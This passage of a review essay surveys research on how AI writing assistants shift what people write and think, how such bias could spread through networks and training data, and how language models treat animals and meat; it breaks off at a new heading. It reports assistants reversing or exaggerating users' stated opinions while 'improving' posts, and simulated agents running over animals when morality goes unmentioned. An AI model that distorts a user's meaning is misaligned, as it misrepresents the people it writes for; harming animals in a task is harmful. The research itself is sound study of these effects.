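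The self-written column matters most for explaining the change in attitudes. Each suggestion on a topic was associated with about four and a half more words on that topic in the final post, and the writer had typed almost two of them. Counting only accepted text would miss more than 40% of the association.

Part of the association in these figures must come from writers influencing the suggestions, because the assistant continued whatever they had typed. A person who brought up addiction would get more suggestions about addiction. Longer posts also contain more pauses, and therefore more suggestions as well as more words. The 0.64 is also a flawed measure of pass-through, because some topics come up often in almost any discussion of social media, with or without an assistant. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their work is not strictly causal.

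Comparing the groups is safer because people were assigned to them at random. People with the critical assistant devoted more of their text to addiction, bullying and loneliness than people writing alone, while those with the favourable one wrote more about global connections and about friends and family. Both groups covered a narrower range of topics than people writing alone. The assistants therefore changed what people wrote about, but it is less certain how much of that change came through people's own words.

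### A change of stance and a change of subject

Suppose a local newspaper asks its readers what they think of factory farming. A woman who buys cheap chicken, but feels uneasy about how the birds live, begins a reply. She types "Factory farming has" and pauses. Her writing assistant suggests "kept food affordable for families on low incomes". She agrees, so she accepts it and adds a sentence about her own shopping bill. When she pauses again, it suggests that the industry also provides jobs in places with little other work. Her cousin works in a packing plant, so she keeps that sentence and writes about him. After five sentences the reply seems complete, and she posts it without having mentioned how the birds live.

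If the assistant had suggested that chickens don't mind crowding, she would have deleted the sentence. That kind of suggestion encourages a change of stance, meaning a different answer to a question the writer is already considering. The sentences about prices and jobs changed the subject instead. She believes every claim in her reply, and she might well give the same answer as before if a survey asked her about the birds, but the reply leaves out her unease.

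One participant whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed agreed with the assistant that social media is harmful, but admitted, "I probably would've given a different reason". The participant's argument changed even though their stance didn't. The researchers compare this to agenda-setting, the long-standing idea in media research that the press influences what people think about more than what they think.

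A change of subject is harder to notice because people check suggestions one at a time. The woman can ask whether a sentence about food prices is true, but nothing on the screen prompts her to ask what is missing. She also can't compare her reply with the one she would have written without suggestions. An earlier study of film reviews, *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (2022), found that writers noticed a biased assistant when its opinion differed somewhat from theirs and missed the bias when the two matched. One reviewer thought the suggestions were negative because the system knew the film was bad. If people notice bias because they disagree with a suggestion, they will rarely notice it in a series of true and relevant sentences.

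Researchers, too, can miss a change of subject. Judges who label each sentence as for or against factory farming, as the judges in the 2023 experiment did for social media, would record only that the woman's reply was favourable. An assistant could appear balanced by this measure if it offered equal numbers of sentences on each side but discussed only economics, citing cheap meat in favour and low wages against. Its users would still write less about animals than they otherwise would. Likewise, an assistant that brought up only animals could appear balanced while leading its users to write less about the price of food.

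### Writers who resist

Some people resist the suggestions. Three of the 19 people interviewed experienced the assistant mainly as an intrusion. The trained writer typed quickly to keep suggestions from appearing. Another found them unoriginal, an average view with no connection to the participant's own life. The third grew annoyed at how positive they were. Some of the people who accepted no suggestions in the 2023 experiment may have been resisting too, though others perhaps just preferred to type.

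Some people reacted against the suggestions. The annoyed participant wanted to replace the positive suggestions with something much more negative, and another said that a suggestion "made me want to push back at it". In these cases, the assistant appears to have led people to express the opposite view more strongly. The pass-through estimates already include such people, because they are averages over everyone who had the assistant.

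Writers who argue against a suggestion are more likely to keep their stance than their subject. For example, an animal advocate who sees the line about affordable food may still oppose factory farming, but spend the whole reply on prices and the hidden costs of cheap meat. Writers may also keep thinking about a suggestion after rejecting it. One participant described thinking back to a rejected suggestion and wanting to put a personal spin on it.

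### Attempts to reduce reliance

Several experiments published in 2026 tried to make writers rely less on the assistant, with modest success. The most encouraging result comes from *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026), in which 149 people in India and the United States wrote about topics such as a favourite food or holiday, with short suggestions from GPT-4o. Before writing, some of them saw a bar chart of GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions about values. The assistant supplied 24% of the finished text for people who saw the chart and 36% for those who did not. The essays by people who saw the chart also resembled one another less and more often contained personal details.

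Two other groups filled in a survey of their own values first, and one of these saw its answers next to the model's. The researchers had expected the direct comparison to help most, but neither group relied on the assistant significantly less than people without a chart. The successful result is also less certain than it seems, because the statistical test treated each person's two essays as independent. Most of the suggestions had nothing to do with the values on the chart, so the chart probably didn't help people to spot slanted sentences. It may just have reminded them that the suggestions reflected a point of view and that they had their own. Gao and colleagues did not test whether the chart kept the assistant from changing people's attitudes.

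Explaining how an assistant works may even lead people to accept more of its errors. In *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026), 48 people wrote cover letters with an assistant designed to put a language error into two of every five suggestions. Half of them watched a video on how to use it, and the other half watched a longer one that also explained how it produced its suggestions. The second group accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters, and their finished letters contained more errors. Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the system led people to trust it too much. However, fewer people in that group were native English speakers (42% against 67%). The researchers found no sign that this explained the difference, but with so few participants they could easily have missed such an effect.

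In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) built an editor that shows how closely a person's text matches the assistant's. In a trial with four people, the editor seemed to make them more aware of what they had reused. Awareness may not be enough, since Röttger and colleagues found that writers objected to many of the ways AI distorted how they came across, but still preferred the AI-assisted text after learning of the distortions.

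None of these measures deals directly with a change of subject. Bhat and colleagues proposed, but did not test, showing inline suggestions only when the writer's direction is already clear. Suggestions that might redirect the argument would move to a sidebar. Naaman's habit of writing down his own view before turning to AI has a similar advantage. Had the woman answering the newspaper done this, she would have written about the chickens before the first suggestion about prices appeared.

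## Assistants that rewrite text without being told to take a side

Ordinary users rarely use an assistant built to argue for one side, like those in the social media experiments. They ask for a blog post or paste in a paragraph to be improved, and nobody tells the model which side to take. If these assistants had no bias, or if the biases of different companies' assistants cancelled out, a feedback loop through training data would pass little bias on to later models.

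A model has the most freedom when the user supplies only a subject. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) combined 212 political issues with 1,000 ways of asking for a text, such as "write a blog about", taken from real conversations with chatbots. It tested these requests on eight models that were current in November 2024. Each model had a usual stance, meaning one taken in at least half of its texts on an issue, on at least 70% of the issues. That stance was often neutral, but for GPT-4o-mini it was for or against on 111 of the 212 issues.

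The models also took very similar positions regardless of which company made them, except on a couple of questions about Chinese politics. A lean that rival products share doesn't average out in a training corpus when their users publish in the same places.

Someone who asks a model to improve the wording of an opinion they have already written would expect the opinion to stay the same, whereas someone who supplies only a subject has left the argument to the model.

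### Nine models and 13 contested topics

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested the claim in their title, *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, by giving nine language models texts that people had written and telling the models to keep the user's voice and meaning. In one task, the models improved Twitter posts about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, in response to bland requests such as "Improve the following post". In the other, they turned single-sentence arguments from the web into posts about abortion, cloning, the death penalty, gun control, marijuana, the minimum wage, nuclear energy and school uniforms. None of the 13 topics concerned animals. LinkedIn offered a similar post-improving tool for more than two years before dropping it in 2026.

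Tsirtsis and colleagues scored the opinion in a text with five embedding models, programs that turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each topic, they averaged the lists for human texts in favour and, separately, for human texts against. A text scored near 1 if its list resembled the average in favour and near 0 if it resembled the average against. The final score was a weighted average of the five models' scores. This method correctly classified about 87% of the Twitter posts and 90% of the web arguments as in favour or against. The bias of an edit is the score of the new version minus the score of the original.

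Google's gemma-3-12b-it significantly shifted the improved posts on all six Twitter topics, against atheism and in favour of the other five. The other models showed a broadly similar pattern, though a few combinations of model and topic had no significant bias. In one example, a feminist had written that trying to make the world better apparently "makes me ugly". The version by Meta's Llama 3.1 called the writer "unapologetically beautiful", and the score rose from 0.70 to 0.97.

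These results leave out rewrites that took the opposite side from the original, because the researchers assumed that few people would post one. Such reversals were common for some models. The table shows how often they happened with gemma-3-12b-it and with OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the only proprietary model of the nine.

| Topic | Gemma: in favour to against | Gemma: against to in favour | GPT: in favour to against | GPT: against to in favour |
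|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | <1% | 61% | <1% | 19% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 6% | 57% | <1% | 15% |
| Abortion (Twitter posts) | 2% | 17% | <1% | 6% |
| Atheism | 19% | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Gun control | <1% | 32% | <1% | 21% |
| Death penalty | 22% | <1% | 11% | 2% |

Some reversals came from missed sarcasm. One person mocked the United Nations for being alarmed that ice cracks in summer and added a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. A model turned this into a sincere warning about thinning Arctic ice, which the writer would presumably notice. The direction of the reversals is more informative than their number, because a model that merely misread people should err in both directions about equally often. The GPT model reversed far fewer posts than Gemma, but on every topic in the table except atheism, its reversals were mostly in the same direction.

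The models don't favour every topic, since they write against the death penalty. In *IssueBench*, too, the models opposed it much more consistently than even Democratic voters in the United States do.

The scoring method could account for some of the bias. The reference texts were all written by people, and polished prose might resemble the texts in favour for reasons unrelated to opinion. Feminism, which had the most reversals, was also the Twitter topic on which the method made the most mistakes (18%). When Tsirtsis and colleagues told Gemma to support conservative or liberal views, the scores moved as expected, so they do respond to real differences of opinion. But the scores could still all be too high by a similar amount. The researchers recommend repeating the work with human judges.

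Asking for less editing may not solve the problem. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three models 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. Even when asked only for grammar corrections or minimal edits, the models changed the meaning more than the students had when they revised their own essays. One student had concluded that the advantages "do not outweigh the persistent cons". A model asked to correct the grammar changed this to say that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits. In the main comparison, however, the models also received an expert's comments on each essay, which gave them a reason to alter more than the grammar. The paper also reports that the edits favoured self-driving cars, but it supports this with examples rather than a count.

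### Why edits lean as they do

To test whether models edit texts towards their own stated opinions, Tsirtsis and colleagues had the models complete statements that began "I believe that" for each topic, and compared the opinions in these statements with the bias in the edits. The correlation was 0.41, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Stated opinions can therefore account for only about 17% of the variation in editing bias (0.41 squared). So a model's answer to a question about eating meat would be a weak guide to how it edits a user's post about dinner.

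Atheism was the clearest exception. The models' own statements were favourable to it, but their edits tended to make posts less so. Tone may be part of the reason. One person had joked nervously about being asked so often whether they would become a vicar. The improved version asked for prayers, and its score fell from 0.23 to 0.06. A warmer post about religion looks like a post against atheism, even when it doesn't discuss whether God exists. Tone would also explain why Gemma made posts more favourable to both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, which would be odd if its edits followed its stated political views.

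Other studies partly support this explanation. In the UK experiment by Röttger and colleagues, readers found AI-assisted paragraphs more hopeful and optimistic than unassisted ones, and less angry or disgusted. But Abdulhai and colleagues found that models added negative words as well as positive ones.

If tone matters this much, an assistant's effect on writing about animals could depend on the post. A warmer tone would make a post about a barbecue more favorable to meat and a post about a vegan meal more favorable to vegan food. But complaints about how farms treat animals often rely on anger and disgust, and an assistant that softened those emotions would weaken the complaints. None of these studies tested whether this happens.

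Developers can also make an assistant favor one side with an instruction that doesn't mention a side. Tsirtsis and colleagues examined "Explain this post", a feature on X in which the model Grok adds background to other people's posts. They gave Grok 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion. Its remarks supported the post's position 35% of the time for pro-choice posts and more than half the time for pro-life posts. X's published instructions to Grok include a line about "challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". Without that line, the difference was no longer significant. The study covered only one feature and one topic, using posts from 2016, but whoever wrote the line probably couldn't have predicted its effect on remarks about abortion from the wording alone.

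### What writers accept and what readers see

In their UK study, Röttger and colleagues had people decide whether to publish the AI's text, which Tsirtsis and colleagues did not do. The 1,501 writers each responded to three political propositions from a list of 100 that the researchers had balanced between left and right. For each one, they rated their agreement, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote another paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the writer's own paragraph.

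The writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and most of their changes were small. In 63% of cases they preferred the AI version to their own. In just over half of those cases, they said it expressed their opinion better.

A separate group of 10,017 readers then rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had been involved. The researchers left out cases where the writer had preferred the unassisted paragraph, since those writers would be unlikely to publish the AI version. On scales from 0 to 100, the AI versions made their writers seem 4.5 points more extreme in their political opinions, 7.8 points more confident and 0.8 points less open to changing their minds. Supplying more text reduced the distortion, which averaged 10.5 points across 20 such scales when the model had only the rating to work from and 4.8 points when it rewrote a full paragraph.

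The writers edited little, so most of what the models wrote stayed in the text. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that low stakes may partly explain this, but the writers may also have liked what they read.

An assistant can make people sound more extreme without preferring either side. If supporters and opponents are equally numerous and the assistant moves both groups away from the middle by the same amount, the average opinion stays where it was, but if one side is larger, the average moves towards that side. Suppose that 80% of the texts about eating meat defend it, 20% oppose it, and an assistant moves every text 4 points away from the middle. The average then moves 2.4 points towards the majority (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 4).

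Abdulhai and colleagues found what looks like the opposite effect. They had 100 people write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them a chatbot to use as they liked. The share of neutral essays was 69% higher among those who let it write much of the essay than among people without a chatbot. Those who used it only for advice or information wrote essays much like the unassisted ones. People chose how much to use it, so those with no strong opinion may have been the most likely to let it write for them. The two results are also compatible, because the models in the UK study always received the writer's position, while someone who pastes in an essay question may not give the chatbot a position to exaggerate.

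Instructions did little to stop the exaggeration. In a follow-up with 769 writers, Röttger and colleagues added 113 words to the model's prompt, explaining the problem and telling the model not to distort the writer's stance. Perceived extremity rose by 6.2 points with this instruction and 7.4 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The increase fell to 3.4 points when the model generated several versions and software trained on the readers' earlier ratings picked the one that seemed closest to the writer's stance. But writers then preferred the AI paragraph in 49% of cases, down from 59%.

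### Suggestions about favourite foods

An ordinary autocomplete can influence what people write even when it hasn't been told to promote a view. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write four short texts in English, including one about their favourite food. Some wrote alone, while others received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o. The prompt to the model didn't mention a country. In early trials, the researchers tried adding "Give American suggestions", but dropped the line because the model tended to make Western suggestions without it.

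The first food the model suggested was always pizza or sushi. Three of the 36 Indian participants who saw suggestions chose sushi as their favourite, and none of the 24 who wrote alone did. That difference could easily be luck, because even if the suggestions had no effect, all three would end up in the larger group about one time in five. The first festival the model suggested was always Christmas, but the share of Indian participants who wrote about it was almost the same with suggestions (14%) as without (12.5%). Agarwal and colleagues say that the sample is too small for firm conclusions about people's choices.

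The evidence on how people described their food is better. One Indian participant who wrote alone about biryani mentioned the Malabar style of cooking it, nutmeg, lemon pickle and the Mughals. Another, who had suggestions, praised its "rich flavors and spices". The researchers picked these examples, but their measurements on all four texts also indicate that Indian and American writing was more alike with suggestions. A classifier could tell Indian from American writers 91% of the time when they wrote alone and 84% of the time with suggestions. The average similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 1 means identical. The statistical test for the rise in similarity overstates the certainty, because it treated thousands of pairs of texts as independent although they came from a few dozen people.

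Much of what people publish about meat, such as recipes and restaurant reviews, is closer to these texts than to a debate. An assistant could change which dishes people mention and how they describe them without any writer taking a position on animals.

### How a bias could spread among readers

An edited post can also affect people who have never used an assistant. They read it, adjust their views a little and write posts of their own. Tsirtsis and colleagues describe this with a mathematical model adapted from one that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. In the model, an opinion is a number between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour).

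Each person starts with an innate opinion and never entirely abandons it. In every round, the person's new opinion is a weighted average of the innate opinion and the opinions in other people's posts. The weight on the innate opinion, λ, measures stubbornness. If λ is 0.3, the posts count for the remaining 70%. The model also specifies whose posts each person reads and how much influence each writer has.

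The assistant edits the posts before anyone reads them. It turns an opinion x into

m × x + (1 − m) × ν

where m is the share of the writer's opinion that survives and ν is the assistant's neutral point, the one opinion that it leaves unchanged. If m and ν are both 0.9, a post with an opinion of 0.4 comes out at 0.45. The second part of the formula is the same for every post, whoever wrote it. For the reader, this is like having one extra neighbour who always holds the opinion ν and never listens to anybody. Tsirtsis and colleagues call it an "invisible neighbor".

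Suppose a group has an average opinion of 0.4 and everyone uses this assistant. Its one-off bias, the change it makes to the posts before people have influenced one another, is 0.05. After one round, the average opinion rises by 0.035, because people give the posts a weight of 0.7. Their next posts start slightly higher, and the assistant raises them again. The total rise is 0.057 after two rounds and 0.071 after three. Each increase is 63% of the previous one (0.9 × 0.7), so the total levels off at about 0.095.

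If everyone is equally stubborn and has as much influence on others as others have on them, the ratio of the long-run shift to the one-off bias is

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

With λ = 0.3 and m = 0.9, this is 0.7 / 0.37, or about 1.9. The ratio depends heavily on stubbornness. With the same assistant, it falls to 0.91 if λ is 0.5 and to 0.24 if λ is 0.8. So if people are very stubborn about eating meat, the long-run shift in their opinions would be smaller than the one-off bias in their posts.

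Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on real social networks, where the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The researchers varied how stubborn people were and how many started out in favour, and the highest ratio came from a network of about 81,000 Twitter accounts, with abortion as the topic. In that simulation, a random 60% of users passed every post through edits like those of gemma-3-12b-it and always accepted the result. The starting opinions were artificial, clustered around 0.25 and 0.75.

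Such a high ratio probably requires people who are easily swayed. In the simpler formula, an assistant can produce it only if λ is about 0.1 or less, which means people give their own starting opinion almost no weight. A ratio can also be large just because the one-off bias is tiny. The 8.9 is best read as a ratio the model can produce under favourable conditions, and the researchers call for a large study on a real platform.

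Experiments with readers suggest that assisted text may be more persuasive than unassisted text, an effect the network model leaves out. Röttger and colleagues asked 7,996 people for their views before and after they read other people's paragraphs. AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.4 points further towards the writer's position, on a 100-point scale, than unassisted ones did. The difference was 2.9 points where the assistant had most changed how the writer came across, and close to zero where it had changed this least. Part of this contrast probably arose because the assistant changed impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak.

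The assistant never changes in the network model, so all of this spread among readers happens within one model generation, before any developer has trained a new model on the posts. The spread would still affect the text the developer collects. In the worked example, the group's average opinion settles at about 0.495, but the assistant edits the posts once more before they appear, so the published text averages about 0.535. That is 0.135 above the group's starting average, compared with 0.05 if nobody had been influenced by anyone else's posts.

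## What language models say about animals and meat

Tsirtsis and colleagues did not test any topic about animals, so their network model shows how a bias in edited posts could spread among readers, but not which way that bias would point on animals. Since at least 2022, other researchers have studied what language models write about animals. Most compared the models with an ethical standard, such as giving similar interests equal weight. That comparison doesn't show whether a model leans relative to people, because people may fall equally short of the standard.

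In an early test, Hagendorff and colleagues had GPT-3 list what various animals are good for. For dogs, it listed "companionship, hunting, herding, protection", and for pigs "pork, bacon, ham, sausages". They also tested Delphi, a model trained to give moral judgements. It classed killing a pig on the street as cruel but killing one in a slaughterhouse as acceptable, roughly the distinction most people draw.

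Takeshita and Rzepka (2024), in *Speciesism in Natural Language Processing Research*, asked GPT-4 to judge 163 sentences about eating or otherwise using animals. It classed one as morally wrong, 100 as not wrong and 62 as "unknown". The sentences came from a dataset of everyday moral judgements, whose annotators had marked a dinner of chicken liver, for example, as permissible. GPT-4 therefore mostly agreed with the annotators or gave no verdict. When asked to consider anti-speciesism and veganism, it classed 101 of the same sentences as wrong.

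### Recognising speciesism and condemning it

In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) ran three studies on newer models. For the first, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write short first-person statements that treat animals as things for people to use, then checked them by hand. The resulting benchmark contains 1,003 statements about 44 species, and more than half of the statements are about meat. In a typical one, the speaker praises a pigskin jacket as soft and durable. Seventeen models from six developers classified each statement as speciesist or not, and separately as morally wrong or acceptable.

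On average, the models classified 86% of the statements as speciesist but only 34% as wrong. The share they called wrong ranged from 19% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 53% for Llama 3.3 70B. It was 49% for statements about fur, 38% for hunting, 30% for leather and 28% for meat. Across three successive Gemini models, the share fell from 46% to 34% to 30%, so newer versions were not reliably more critical.

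Jotautaitė and colleagues conclude that the models can recognise speciesism but rarely condemn it. The claim about recognition is less secure than it sounds, because every statement in the benchmark was speciesist. A model that labelled any sentence about an animal as speciesist would have scored 100%.

The 34% is also hard to interpret because no people took the test. Someone who eats meat and wears leather would presumably find nothing wrong with the jacket. If only a quarter of people would condemn the average statement, 34% would mean that the models side with animals more than people do.

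### Models compared with people

In the second study, Jotautaitė and colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, each question from three psychological tests 50 times. They compared the answers with results for Americans from three earlier studies, all of which Caviola co-wrote.

| Test | Adults' average | Range of the seven models' averages | How to read the score |
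|---|---|---|---|
| Speciesism Scale | 3.64 | 1.84 to 3.30 | 1 is least speciesist, 7 is most |
| Humans or dogs in sinking boats | 9.89 | 13.41 to 14.97 | 0 is no preference, 14.97 is always saving humans |
| Humans or pigs in sinking boats | 12.30 | 14.31 to 14.97 | 0 is no preference, 14.97 is always saving humans |
| Medicine for a human or an equally capable chimpanzee (both highly capable) | 1.72 | 4.00 for all seven | 1 is definitely the human, 4 is no preference |

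The Speciesism Scale measures how far a person agrees with six statements, such as "Humans have the right to use animals however they want to". The models' scores average 2.44, which is 1.2 below the average of the 1,122 people. The standard deviation among those people was 1.25, so the effect size is about 1. This is large by the usual convention, though Jotautaitė and colleagues describe the models as slightly less speciesist than people.

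The difference may still have little bearing on what the models say about meat. The scale appears in published papers, so it was probably in the models' training data, and they could have learned which answers sound ethical. Its statements are also rather extreme. Many people who eat pork would deny that humans may use animals however they want, so a model could score low and still suggest meals with meat.

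In the boat dilemmas, one boat carries humans and the other carries dogs or pigs. Nobody on board can swim, and there is time to save only one boat. The numbers range from one on each side to 100 against one. The models could answer "can't decide", but they almost always saved the humans, even when this meant saving one human rather than 100 dogs. Adults did so less consistently, and children aged five to nine had almost no preference between humans and dogs. The models favoured humans more strongly than adults did, by about 0.6 standard deviations when the animals were dogs and about 0.5 when they were pigs.

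The results differed in the third test, in which a human and a chimpanzee are both dying and there is medicine for only one. People favoured the human even when the description gave the two equal cognitive abilities or made the chimpanzee more capable. None of the seven models had a preference when the abilities were equal, and five favoured the chimpanzee when it was more capable.

Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models give weight to mental ability rather than to species as such. In the boat scenarios, which don't describe the passengers, a model that worked this way would treat the humans as more capable. This explanation fits both results, but the models may have given weight to mental ability because the question mentioned it. They might have done the same with any other trait it mentioned, even an irrelevant one.

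### Farmed animals and pets in generated text

The third study's task is the closest to what a writing assistant does. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet continued openings about killing, processing or eating an animal. When the animal was a pig, cow or chicken, 59% of the continuations were neutral or approving. When it was a cat, dog or dolphin, 95% were objections or refusals. Gemini was an exception, with objections to 71% of the openings about farmed animals too.

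Euphemisms or other distancing language appeared in 54% of the continuations about farmed animals and 22% of those about the other animals. Justifications of violence appeared in 19% and 0.6%, respectively.

Some of this gap probably reflects the law and ordinary practice. Killing a pig for food is legal and routine in the countries whose writing dominates these models' training data, while killing a cat may be a crime. People given the same openings would surely also treat pigs and cats differently. Jotautaitė and colleagues did not test people, so their study shows that farmed animals fare worse than pets in the models' text, but not whether the gap is larger than in people's text.

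### Audits of 2026 models

By 2026, researchers had begun testing how models treat animals in ordinary tasks where nobody asks for a moral judgment. Most of this work comes from one small group, Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, and its collaborators. They want models to give animals more weight and measure how far each model falls short.

Luong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Hold Their Values?*, tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on 1,088 conversations each. Each conversation opens with an everyday question, such as whether all citrus-spray bark collars are basically the same. The researchers then raise animal welfare directly and push back three times against the model's position, for instance by asking how one decision can matter when there are billions of animals. Scores were highest for companion animals, lower for wild animals, and lowest for farmed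 animals and invertebrates. The preference for pets over farmed animals has therefore persisted beyond the models of 2025. The exact scores are less reliable because another language model assigned them. In a sample of 40 conversations, it rated how well positions held up 0.27 higher than human experts did, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Other results have been less stable. Faunalytics' *CompassionBench*, an article by the makers of a public ranking, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first for its reasoning about animal welfare, although the previous version, Opus 4.5, had ranked last. The makers attribute the jump to an instruction about harm to animals in Anthropic's document of principles for its models, but they did not test this. A lean that changes so much between versions would be hard for a feedback loop to reinforce. A developer can also remove such a lean by accident. In *Alignment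 midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026), researchers trained a small model to show concern for animals, but its advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated training.

In *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), nine models drove tractors in a simulated corn harvest. Whenever an animal blocked the route, the model could drive over it without penalty or go around it, which usually took a little extra fuel. One version of the instructions stated that the crew would be scored on deliveries, teamwork and whether it behaved morally. With that version, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra drove over 0.4% of the animals it met. When the researchers removed the references to morality, it drove over all of them. Five other models that reason before answering also drove over at least 84% of the animals without those references, although most of the five spared nearly all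 of the animals when the references were included.

All nine models drove over wild animals more often than farm animals, by between 0.6 and 24.5 percentage points. This seems to reverse the pattern in the 2025 text completions, but that study compared farmed animals with cats, dogs and dolphins, while the wild animals in the field included opossums and boars. Farm animals are also property, and Brazilek and colleagues suspect that the models spared them partly for their economic value. A model can apparently favour or disfavour farmed animals, depending on the task and the animals they are compared with.

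### Verdicts, defaults and wording

A language model's text can show an attitude towards animals in at least three ways. It can contain an explicit verdict, such as "eating meat is acceptable". It can include a default that the model supplied because the user did not specify, such as chicken in a recipe when the user asked only for a quick dinner. The attitude can also show in the wording, such as "livestock" for a group of cows or "it" for a hen.

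A man writing a pasta bake recipe for a food blog could meet all three kinds of suggestion. If his assistant suggests that there is nothing wrong with eating meat, he will notice the opinion and probably delete it as out of place, even if he agrees. If it suggests adding diced chicken, he only has to decide whether that would taste good. If it changes "the hens who laid the eggs" to "the hens that laid the eggs", he will most likely assume it is correcting his grammar.

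An assistant is therefore more likely to pass on defaults and wording than verdicts. The writers whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed accepted sentences they didn't disagree with, and a recipe step contains little to disagree with. Baumler and Daumé found that people override unconventional suggestions more readily than conventional ones, and chicken in a pasta bake is conventional. Defaults and wording can also appear in far more texts, though each instance conveys less opinion than a verdict would. A verdict on meat fits only texts about whether to eat it, but a default can appear in any text about food, and a choice of pronoun in any text that mentions an animal.

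A default is a lean only if it differs from what people write on their own. Even a model that learned from people's recipes may differ from them, because the way software picks words can exaggerate a majority. If 60% of quick dinners in the corpus contain meat, and the choice comes down to one word, a model that reproduces the corpus exactly would suggest meat 60% of the time. Developers often adjust the selection to favour likely words. One such setting squares the probabilities and rescales them, which raises meat's share to 69% (0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16)). An assistant that always picks the most likely word would suggest meat every time. This kind of exaggeration may explain why the first food GPT-4o suggested to people in India and the United States was always pizza or sushi.

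None of these audits counted how often models put meat in a recipe when nobody had asked for it. The closest evidence comes from *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026), which had ten models book outings for users who never mentioned animals. In each of 13 scenarios, the model chose among six to eight options, at least one of which involved exploiting animals. Picking at random would have avoided those options 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided them 64.7% of the time, and the other nine models did so significantly less often than chance, down to 19% for GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2.

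However, the researchers had deliberately made the animal option the closest match to each request. A human travel agent might well also book a bullfight for a user who wants an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that they would need to know what human agents book to distinguish disregard for animals from doing what the customer asked.

The models avoided a swim with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time, but a camel ride in Morocco only 2% of the time. They tended to avoid an activity more often when a larger share of the public discussion of it concerned animal welfare (correlation 0.58). With only 13 activities, this is suggestive at best, but it is what one would expect if models learn their defaults from the balance of text about each subject. If so, assisted text could affect later models' defaults by changing that balance.

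Most of the evidence on wording concerns the text that models learn from. Takeshita and Rzepka describe an earlier analysis of English Wikipedia, which found that writers seldom use "who" for animals, though they use it relatively often for dogs and cats. Jotautaitė and colleagues' counts of euphemisms show that models' own wording also varies with the animal. No one appears to have tested whether an assistant that polishes a text makes its language about animals more distant.

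A survey of a model's stated opinions can miss all this. Unlike a request for a quick dinner, a question about the ethics of eating meat brings up morality, and the harvest experiment suggests how much that can matter. Someone could ask GPT-5.6 Terra whether animals matter, get a sympathetic answer, and learn little about what it does when the subject is corn. On other topics, too, stated opinions were only loosely related to editing bias. Counting how often a model raises animal welfare would not settle the question either, because Luong and colleagues' scoring rules count a lecture on welfare as an inappropriate reply to a question about seasoning chicken soup.

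### Which way the lean points

The models tested in 2025 stated milder attitudes to animals than people did, by about one standard deviation. When they had to choose between humans and dogs or pigs, they put humans first more often than people did, by about half a standard deviation. The third step of the loop, that assistants lean one way on animals and meat, is therefore probably false for the subject as a whole, though it could still hold for narrower questions.

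An assistant's preference for humans over animals could affect what people write about animal testing, culls and dogs that bite children, though nobody has measured this.

In writing that argues about animal welfare directly, suggestions may favour the animals. Brazilek and Dunn (2026), in *Assert, don't describe*, tested two small models that had not been through post-training. They used 50 questions or scenarios about animals, each with one ending that supported animal welfare and another that acknowledged the concern but reached a different conclusion. Both models gave the supportive ending the higher average probability per word fragment on 48 of the 50. Autocomplete also depends on which continuation is more probable. But an ending that concedes a point and then argues against it may be less predictable whatever opinion it expresses, so 48 out of 50 probably overstates the preference.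 Here too, nobody tested people on the same items.

It is unknown which way assistants shift recipes, restaurant reviews and the other everyday writing in which meat mostly appears. The best guess seems to be towards convention, because the corpus supplies conventional defaults, word selection can exaggerate them, and writers seldom object to them. Brazilek and Dunn point out that people rarely ask a model for its view of animal welfare and are more likely to encounter it in answers about diet, recipes or pets. If these guesses are right, assisted text could make the arguments about animals in a future corpus more sympathetic to them and put more meat in its descriptions of meals, and a later model could learn both tendencies.

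## Whether views on meat and animals move as easily as other opinions

An assistant's bias about meat carries over into people's unaided writing only if it also changes what they think. Experiments have found that writing with an opinionated assistant changed people's views about social media, standardised testing and several political issues, but nobody appears to have published one in which people wrote about meat, farming or animals. The closest co-writing studies are about food rather than animals. Jakesch and colleagues cite earlier work in which a biased assistant affected restaurant reviews, and Agarwal and colleagues had people write about a favourite food. The evidence for the fourth step of the loop, that views on animals and meat can also change this way, is therefore indirect, and comes mainly from people who talked with chatbots and from trials that tried to get people to eat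 less meat.

### A conversation with ChatGPT about meat

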